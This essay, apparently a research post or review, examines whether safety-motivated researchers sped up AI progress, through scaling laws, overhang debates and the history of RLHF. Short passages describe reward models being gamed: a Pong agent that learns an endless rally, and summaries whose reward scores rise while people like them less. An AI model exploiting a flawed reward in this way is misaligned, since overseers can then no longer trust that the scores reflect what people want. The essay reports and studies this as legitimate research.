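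### Why the founders started OpenAI

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had given $10 million to AI safety research a month earlier. Both men therefore count as safety-motivated, at least by what they said at the time.

OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement describes a non-profit that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good, or enormous damage if built or used incorrectly. They wanted its benefits spread widely and a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

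The emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI are much more direct about Google. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed a laboratory with the mission of creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed.

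These emails show at least three motives, including fear of an accident or misuse, which is safety in the ordinary sense, and fear of concentrated power. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he believed its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but objected that Musk's own demands for control could lead to another.

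The third motive is the wish to win. Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had pushed Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, and that the two men discussed DeepMind's progress. Someone could pursue hard tech or take an interest in DeepMind's progress without worrying about risk.

Musk's dislike of Google was partly about safety too. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* mentions his quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who considered it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. Page's view gave Musk a reason to want the leading laboratory to have a different owner. But a second laboratory makes AI safer only if it stays ahead of the first or persuades it to be careful, and competition gives both a reason to hurry.

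Hassabis saw this problem. According to the *Book review*, he had hoped to manage the risk by gathering the best developers in a single team. He had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and another early backer of OpenAI, to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. Hassabis felt that they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. The safety community was also divided over OpenAI. Within days of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that openly shared AI would also reach careless and malicious people. Ngo says such public criticism stayed rare until ChatGPT.

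Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and presented Anthropic as a safety and research company. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Ngo says its staff sometimes justify their work by the need to promote alignment and sometimes by the need to beat OpenAI or China. He argues that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, helped create the problem by racing for OpenAI, then tried to solve it by racing for Anthropic.

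### DQN, AlphaGo and PPO

DeepMind's first well-known result was the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Volodymyr Mnih led the work, which the company released in 2013 with seven games and extended to 49 in 2015. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move, training reduces the gap between that estimate and

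r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the network expects 10 points from a move, but the move earns 1 point and leads to a situation worth 12, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 12.88 and the estimate should rise.

The work did not address safety, although Legg and Hassabis co-wrote the 2015 paper. But Legg had long regarded games as a path to AGI. In his Halloween talk, he described a program that had learned simple games, including Pac-Man, without built-in strategy. Asked in 2011 which milestone would suggest that human-level AI was within five years, he said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it had learned from one to another. DQN achieved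 much of the first part, but it did not transfer what it learned between games, since each game needed a newly trained network.

A team led by David Silver and Aja Huang built AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. One neural network proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Hassabis was an author of the AlphaGo paper, but Legg was not. The paper does not discuss safety.

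OpenAI's counterpart is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and four colleagues published in 2017. Reinforcement learning can go wrong when a program changes its behaviour too much on the strength of a small batch of experience. PPO compares the probability of an action under the new and old versions of the program, and calls the ratio ρ. It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

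where A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps ρ within a band, usually with ε = 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 10 per cent, the program gains nothing by raising it beyond 12 per cent until it has collected new data.

The PPO paper does not mention safety. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says Schulman was sympathetic enough to safety to co-write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical safety problems in machine learning, but worked mainly on reinforcement learning. PPO simplifies a method that Schulman published at Berkeley before OpenAI existed.

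As with GELU, safety-motivated people contributed to these techniques, which would count as capabilities research on any definition. Others were also working on similar problems. Q-learning dates from 1989, and Facebook had a neural-network Go program in 2015, though it was much weaker than AlphaGo. Without DeepMind, someone else would probably have produced results like DQN and AlphaGo, though AlphaGo might have come several years later because it needed a large team and a great deal of computing power.

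### What a company changes that a technique does not

The counterfactual for GELU is fairly simple because Swish could have replaced it. But a company keeps producing techniques for as long as it can pay people, so the effect of founding one includes far more than its first papers.

Part of that effect was financial. In 2010 DeepMind had no product to show investors, and less than four years later its founders sold it to Google for about half a billion dollars. Other investors could see from the price that AGI research could make money. Soares, whose request to stop advancing capabilities came up earlier, says DeepMind was at the forefront of hype around AGI from about 2013 to 2016. He thinks it later deliberately played down the excitement, probably to its own disadvantage, and he praises it for that.

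Companies also bid for the same researchers. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk by email that DeepMind was about to make massive counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay. Higher salaries attract people to a field, and researchers who move between companies take knowledge with them.

The effect of competition is harder to trace but may matter most. Worry about DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Mallaby's account, OpenAI then launched ChatGPT first, which forced Google to act. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that Google had greatly underestimated how well the public would tolerate tools that make things up. Hassabis said he had succeeded as an inventor of AI but failed as its steward.

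Companies can contribute to safety in the same ways. They pay safety researchers, give them access to the best models, and have executives whom politicians will listen to. Whether this outweighs the faster progress depends on who would have led the field otherwise.

### Would other companies have done the same?

The pseudonymous LessWrong author 307th argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made warnings about AI credible, because people pay attention when those who build a technology call it dangerous. In 307th's view, without these companies, Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory), Meta and the chip maker NVIDIA would most likely have led the field, and their executives would have told the public that AI risk was science fiction.

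307th's essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) applies the same reasoning to individuals. 307th argues that when people who worry about risk refuse to work on capabilities, they slow the field only slightly and leave it to people who don't worry. The essay cites the prominent signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, many of whom owed their standing to capabilities research.

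In the comments, 307th assumes for the sake of argument that theorists can solve alignment without access to large models, that every developer will then adopt the solution, that finding it will take decades, and that the three companies have brought superintelligence forward by one to five years. 307th also assumes that humanity's best chance is a complete halt, which none of the companies' chief executives supports. Even then, 307th argues, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman have made a halt more likely by admitting that AI might kill everyone. But 307th accepts that if a halt is not achievable and the other assumptions hold, the companies did harm.

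The record supports part of this. Google researchers invented the Transformer and BERT, so Google had the ability to lead. Companies were also investing in the field for commercial reasons before Google bought DeepMind. Google had been building its own AI laboratory since 2011, and Facebook opened one in 2013. It is less clear that the alternatives would have been less careful in practice. Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT and held them back, mostly out of caution about its products and reputation. That delay would still have gained time. One reply to 307th's essay argues that a company with fewer people worried about AI safety would presumably also make less progress, at least at the margin.

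Karen Hao takes nearly the opposite view in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. *What just happened?* quotes a passage in which she writes that OpenAI repeatedly justified itself by claiming that AGI was inevitable, when everything it did was "the opposite of inevitable". She attributes what happened to OpenAI's billionaire founders, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money. In her view, the enormous cost of its models and the race to enlarge them could only have come from OpenAI.

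Google's hesitation is some evidence for Hao's view, and so is DeepMind's. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's leaders paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models. The two best-placed rivals were not pursuing the same direction as quickly as OpenAI. But this shows only that OpenAI moved first, not that nobody else ever would have.

Ngo rejects Hao's view because he thinks it neglects Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing getting cheaper. If only a lavishly funded laboratory can afford to train a model today, many groups will be able to afford it some years later, and one of them will try. This is a good reply to the claim Ngo attributes to Hao, that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. But the quoted passage is mainly about the cost and the race, and cheaper computing does not explain why companies would spend so much so quickly. OpenAI could have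 had a large effect on the speed and expense of the technology's development even if it had little effect on whether the technology would exist.

Ngo does not accept 307th's defence either. He argues that safety-motivated people played a major role in advancing the frontier and kept excusing themselves by saying that someone else would do it anyway. In his account, the most likely "someone else" was usually another group of people who said they cared about alignment and were using the same excuse. Each group could be right that the others would go ahead, and together they could still have made AI arrive sooner. He calls this a colossal coordination failure.

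307th replies that worried people were never the only ones developing AI. If they had all withdrawn, the others would have continued, so no agreement among the worried could have stopped AI. Ngo's argument requires only the weaker claim that their withdrawal would have slowed it down. The two disagree mainly about how much a delay is worth compared with having worried people in charge. 307th thinks alignment will probably not be very hard, so the main danger is careless developers, and who leads matters more than when AI arrives. Someone who expects alignment to take decades of theoretical work would value the extra years much more.

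Ngo's evidence comes partly from his own memory of DeepMind and OpenAI, and he does not treat the participants' stated motives as authoritative. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably judge such large-scale consequences. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

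## Scaling language models for reasons of safety

Between 2018 and 2021, safety-motivated researchers led much of the work on scaling language models, first at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. This was capabilities research, because larger models are more capable. But some of these researchers argued that larger models would help safety research, whereas Hendrycks never claimed that GELU would make AI safer. Their work therefore falls somewhere between ordinary capabilities research and an alignment project.

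### Amodei's part in GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's first GPT, released in 2018 and mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, had about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In *What just happened?*, Ngo attributes the push towards these larger models to Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team before he co-founded Anthropic.

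Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document, never released, arguing that deep learning would keep improving with more computing power and would not need many new insights. Ngo calls this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher also at OpenAI, had a related idea that he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If AGI might be a much larger version of existing systems, safety researchers could learn something useful by studying those systems.

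Amodei went further and wanted to build the larger versions. In 2019 he told Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model that people could give feedback on, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed. He told Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, that his group had struggled to make language models obey instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger.

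Mallaby lists Christiano with Amodei and Irving as a supporter of aggressive scaling. Ngo corrects this in a footnote, saying Christiano told him he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. Ngo still faults him for keeping the disagreement private, since outsiders took Christiano's successful predictions as a reason to trust OpenAI's plans.

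Amodei led the effort to expand training to 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips for GPT-3. He did this partly to help safety research, but Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

### The scaling law

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, OpenAI published a formula for how much a language model improves with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to their errors:

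L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is high when these probabilities are low. The formula applies when the model has plenty of data and trains until it stops improving.

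Multiplying the number of parameters, N, by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and about 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. A model with a loss of 2.30 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, while a model with a loss of 1.60 is as uncertain as someone choosing among five.

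These are steeply diminishing returns, but they are predictable, which made the formula valuable to developers. A company could train small models cheaply, extend the curve, and estimate how well a model a hundred times larger would predict text before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. The practical advice was to spend money on size and worry less about design.

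They also advised developers on how to divide a larger budget. With C standing for computing power and D for the number of training tokens, they recommended

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

A hundred times more computing power would then pay for a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong. Their paper, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, both roughly in proportion to C^0.5. With a hundred times more compute, the model should be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. One reason for the difference was that the OpenAI team had not adjusted its learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training slows down, to the length of each run. This made training on less text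 look worse than it was and contributed to the team's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used a similar amount of computing power to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.5 per cent on MMLU against Gopher's 60. Loss still fell predictably with scale, but the result meant that developers had been building models too large for their data.

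### Who wrote the scaling-laws paper, and who was close behind

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". All three later co-founded Anthropic with their co-author Tom Brown. Ngo also counts Jeffrey Wu, another of the ten authors, as motivated by alignment. The acknowledgements include Christiano, Chris Olah and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. If credit is assigned by person, much of it belongs to the safety community, although founding a safety-minded company in 2021 is only indirect evidence of what someone cared about in 2019.

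If credit is assigned by project, alignment research gets none for the scaling paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Neither the introduction nor the discussion mentions safety. Kaplan and colleagues present the work as a study of how performance depends on scale, and they look forward to larger models. The closest they come to a warning is a remark that smooth improvement in the loss may hide what seem to be qualitative changes in capability.

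Other researchers were already close to the same result. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published scaling curves for several kinds of network in 2017. They found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of OpenAI's recommendation. Chinchilla's answer is between the two. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a paper with similar predictions in September 2019, after OpenAI had completed its work, according to a footnote in the OpenAI paper. Without OpenAI, researchers would probably have had a usable scaling law within months.

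The timing also bears on a claim that Ngo withdrew. He had contrasted people who kept dangerous ideas private with Amodei, whom he called unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. One commenter replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source, some years earlier, that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's view from his position as team leader and senior author. He retracted the claim, though he found it hard to see why a paper would come out against the team leader's wishes and suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei. The footnote about Rosenfeld's paper is consistent with a delay, but suggests that it achieved little, because a similar result came out in the meantime.

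OpenAI had less competition in building large language models than in describing the scaling curve. In 2019, NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and Google trained one with 11 billion. Microsoft trained one with 17 billion in early 2020, and GPT-3 was ten times larger than that. If other companies' models had kept growing at the same rate, one might have reached GPT-3's size a year or two later. But NVIDIA had copied GPT-2's design, so at least some of this competition was a response to OpenAI.

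### Irving's part in Gopher

DeepMind was focused on other approaches. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an AI would need a body, real or simulated, to become intelligent. Its AGI team spent some time developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other, retracing part of evolution. Ngo doubts that anything came of it. Hassabis thought language alone had limited value because words in a text have no connection to the things they describe.

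Irving changed this when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to the passage from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not reveal this to his new colleagues, but he could urge them to hurry. He also reproduced for them "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. The paper answered Hassabis's objection by pointing out that people who write texts live in the world, so their writing already contains much of what they have learned from it.

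In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over the scaling while Irving went on to lead work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. The Gopher paper, published in December 2021, discusses what language models could do for AI safety, so the link with safety is at least on record here. But most of the paper is about how DeepMind trained the model and how well it performs.

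Google's other lab was already building language models, so the company would have had them without Irving. But he seems to have sped up DeepMind. According to Mallaby, DeepMind didn't realize a race had begun until Irving arrived.

### The argument that safety research needs strong models

Amodei told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come. OpenAI therefore looked for systems that were not AGI but presented some of the same difficulties, and hoped that handling them well would prepare it for AGI. Irving's experience at OpenAI supports part of this. His group wanted models to follow instructions, but the available models were too weak.

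Ngo thinks the chain of reasoning connecting scaling to safety became too long. Some researchers were working directly on the hard parts of alignment. Christiano justified his experiments with human feedback as a step towards such work. Amodei then justified larger models as a way to help experiments like Christiano's. Anyone could extend the chain, and in Ngo's view the field stopped checking whether it still led to the original problem. He also argues that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same engineering.

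Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI on tasks people cannot easily check, defends working in steps. He argues that researchers who skip the simple method cannot tell why a complicated one works, and that skipping steps almost always backfires. He accepts that alignment work sped up AI by making it more commercially valuable, but he thinks Ngo assumes the benefits were close to zero.

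Marks may be right about method, and much safety research now depends on large language models, but this doesn't show that the field needed them as early as 2020. If GPT-3 had arrived in 2023, safety researchers could have begun the same experiments then. Building strong models early helps only if it lengthens the time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones, as the overhang argument says it does. Another commenter makes a similar point about problems so obvious that companies will want to fix them anyway, arguing that working on them sooner does not lengthen the time left afterwards.

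### The argument that language models are the safer route

At DeepMind the alternative to language models was reinforcement learning, the method behind DQN. Ngo recalls various people there arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI, and that speeding up their development would therefore be good for safety. An agent that learns only from reward may find a harmful way to get it, whereas a language model starts by imitating human writing and produces text that people can read.

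Ngo objects that language models turned out to be what AI progress needed, so speeding up their development contributed very directly to capabilities. He also questions the sincerity of alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who all scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argues that anyone truly afraid of reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer a new use for it.

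The objection about sincerity is weaker than Ngo suggests. Training from human feedback adjusts a model that has already learned from text, and developers usually penalise it for moving too far from where it started. That is very different from training an agent from scratch on rewards in a simulated world, and a person could consistently fear that method while using human feedback. Ngo allows that the argument may have been reasonable at the time, though he thinks rationalisation is much more likely.

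Marks agrees that language models are safer than what developers might have built instead. He points out that current systems could do great damage but mostly don't. They also write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks without checkable answers. He thinks this is probably largely due to building AI from language models. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck and warns against treating it as proof that the strategy was good.

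This argument has held up best of the three, but with a large qualification. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and act as agents, so the supposedly safer route has partly merged with the one its supporters feared instead of replacing it.

### The argument from overhang

An overhang is unused potential for progress that someone could later use suddenly. Suppose chips keep getting cheaper but nobody trains large models. When a company does try, it can buy enough computing power to jump from weak models to dangerous ones within months. If developers had scaled up earlier, they would have had to wait for better hardware before each advance, and people would have had time to adapt.

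Whether this works depends on what limits progress. Imagine that safety researchers can learn a lot from models trained with 100 units of computing power, and that models become dangerous at 1,600. In 2020 a company can afford 100 units, and falling hardware prices double that amount every two years. The table compares three histories.

| What happens | Useful models | Dangerous models | Years between |
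|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scale up from 2020, limited by hardware prices | 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| Nobody scales up until 2027, then developers catch up within a year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Developers scale up from 2020, and success attracts money that doubles computing power every six months | 2020 | 2022 | 2 |

If hardware prices determine the pace of progress, starting early gains seven years of study without bringing the danger forward. But if early success attracts enough money, the danger arrives six years sooner and starting early gains one year of study.

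Ngo thinks real events have been closer to the table's last row. According to figures he cites, AI investment made up 39 per cent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. He also complains that people used the same argument to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and the discovery of what existing models could do, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. If safety-motivated people find reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to hold progress back.

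Ngo's last objection concerns what some researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take this possibility seriously. Ngo argues that if they are right, work to reduce the hardware overhang was leading straight to such a singularity.

One commenter replies that Ngo has misread the argument. Its proponents accepted that early work would bring advanced AI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower at any given level of capability because the world would have fewer chips when AI reached that level. A software-only singularity would also run more slowly on less hardware. The commenter concedes that impressive early models could attract enough hardware investment to undermine the argument, but had not worked out how large this effect would be.

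In another reply, a commenter argues that investment would have surged whenever the race began, and faster if it had begun later. A later start would therefore have given researchers less time with strong models, the danger in the table's middle row. The commenter admits that the argument needs numbers.

Others have largely given up the overhang argument. Marks calls such arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. A commenter who used to find them extremely convincing now thinks that delaying language models by four years would not have made later progress much faster. Another thinks the attempt to use up the overhang came at almost the worst possible time, because AI may begin to improve itself just as hardware investment is growing fastest.

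There is also little evidence that anyone justified GPT-2 or GPT-3 in this way when OpenAI built them. Ngo traces the general idea to a 2008 debate, but the passages he quotes from Christiano date from 2023, and he remembers hearing it from Altman in 2022 or 2023. By then GPT-3 was at least two years old. There is better evidence that the early scaling was motivated by the wish for stronger models to study, because Amodei expressed that wish to Hao in 2019.

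### Whether the arguments were rationalisations

Ngo mainly argues that people at the AI companies chose these arguments because they already wanted to do the work. Claims about what would otherwise have happened are hard to check, and it is always possible to imagine a future in which a project helps. He thinks many people in the field wanted to have an important influence, and that such influence tends to come with money, prestige and power. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

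Ngo's clearest example is Altman, who argued that faster algorithmic progress would help reduce a possible compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. More factories would increase the supply of hardware, which is hard to reconcile with worrying about having too much. This is good evidence about Altman but much weaker evidence about Amodei or Irving.

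One commenter remembers Amodei getting excited about machine learning, staying up late writing code and saying something like "wow, I think I could actually be really good at this!" The commenter finds this excitement a more believable motive than complicated altruistic reasoning about overhangs. But Amodei could have enjoyed the work and also believed that it helped.

Another reply is that honest disagreement explains most of what Ngo describes. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making them more capable, without deceiving themselves. The same commenter estimates that the safety community sped up progress by at most two to four years in total, because other organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. This is a guess, and even a two-year speed-up would be far larger than anything GELU could have caused.

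A commenter wanted Ngo to compare costs and benefits before calling the reasoning corrupt. Ngo admitted he could not show that a clear-eyed comparison would come out against the work, because the comparison would rest on the same uncheckable claims. He proposed instead that the field treat appeals to such claims as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. The commenter thought this would rule out too many good plans and preferred people to reason about consequences as honestly as they could.

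Ngo's rule would be a reasonable guard against self-deception, but it cannot establish what Amodei and Irving believed. Irving has come closest to giving his own account, in a post about leaving DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

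## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest candidate for a technique that an alignment project produced and the AI industry then adopted. The safety researchers who made RLHF work with modern neural networks stated an alignment purpose at the time, whereas GELU came from ordinary machine-learning research and larger language models helped safety only indirectly, if at all. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money into AI. Researchers still disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, and about how soon someone else would have developed the method.

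### How RLHF works

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate or define in a formula. RLHF relies on this. A person picks the better of two outputs from a model, such as two answers to the same question.

Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every output a score, r, and the scores imply a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

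Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices people made.

Finally, the developers train the original model by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so a model that chases its scores too hard will find outputs that score well and that people dislike. To limit this, developers of language models subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The model learns to maximise the average of

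r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46 points.

The model that does best by this measure gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β). Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and starts out equally likely to give either. A scores 1 point higher. The trained model gives A 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and more than 99 per cent with β = 0.2.

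### The 2017 experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's comparisons could train deep neural networks at a reasonable cost. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

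Christiano and colleagues presented the work as useful for both safety and capabilities from the start. The paper's introduction gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards exactly this, and a robot that maximises a rough formula may not do what the person wants. They connect this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and say that communicating our real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. They also write that overcoming the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

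In the experiments, a person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and usually chose between them in three to five seconds. Contractors gave most of the feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The researchers judged the new behaviours in the last three rows of the table.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
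| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but the agent never beat the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

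People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues put the cost for an Atari game at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. In ordinary play of Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

The experiments also showed how a reward model can go wrong. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally for ever. To address this, they collected new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. They did not penalise drift from the agents' initial behaviour, which was not worth preserving since the agents started as untrained networks.

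### What came from outside alignment research

The formula for preferences is much older than AI safety. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. Researchers had also spent years training agents on people's ratings and rankings before Christiano and colleagues, who cite more than a dozen such papers. They say that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues' work from 2012 and 2014. Their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues.

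These earlier methods worked only on simple problems. Akrour's team used tasks with at most four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features. Wilson's team tested its method on simulated judges. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer, but in settings where an agent could learn good behaviour fairly quickly. The 2017 team's method worked on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and, without hand-coded features, on Atari games. Because people compared short clips instead of whole runs, the team gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's, using less than ten times as much human time.

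The reinforcement-learning algorithms were general-purpose and came from DeepMind and Berkeley. The penalty for drifting had a similar origin. In 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues at Google used one to keep a music generator close to the melodies it had learned from while rewarding it for following rules of composition. OpenAI adopted the idea when it applied RLHF to language models in 2019.

Alignment research produced at least one forerunner. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward. Christiano and colleagues say their method could count as a case of this game. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, and they don't claim to have invented learning from preferences.

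Someone else would probably have combined preferences with deep networks within a few years. A research field was already working on learning from preferences, and almost everyone in machine learning was adopting deep networks. In 2019, the year OpenAI first used RLHF on a language model, Florian Böhm and colleagues in Germany trained a system to write summaries using a reward learned from human ratings. It is less clear that an academic group would have kept going until the method worked on a model the size of GPT-3.

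### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI's researchers started with GPT-2 and then worked on summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. When the researchers deliberately pushed the training too far, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

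This won some approval from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually very critical of work at AI companies. According to a comment on *What just happened?*, he was happy that the team had realised the method would break down under too much pressure and had then measured how much. Ngo called this a surprising and useful fact, and said it moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

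InstructGPT followed in early 2022. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 with PPO, Schulman's algorithm. They presented this as alignment research, meant to make models do what users intend. Christiano and Leike were among the authors. OpenAI made the new models the default in its paid service more than a month before the paper came out.

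The method also needed little computing power. Reinforcement learning on the largest model took less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3's original training, so a company that already had a large model could make it much more useful for very little extra money.

Schulman, meanwhile, was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman arguing that this was an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could check facts online. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved that it was obviously a bad argument. WebGPT has a stated alignment purpose, but a much weaker one than the 2017 paper's.

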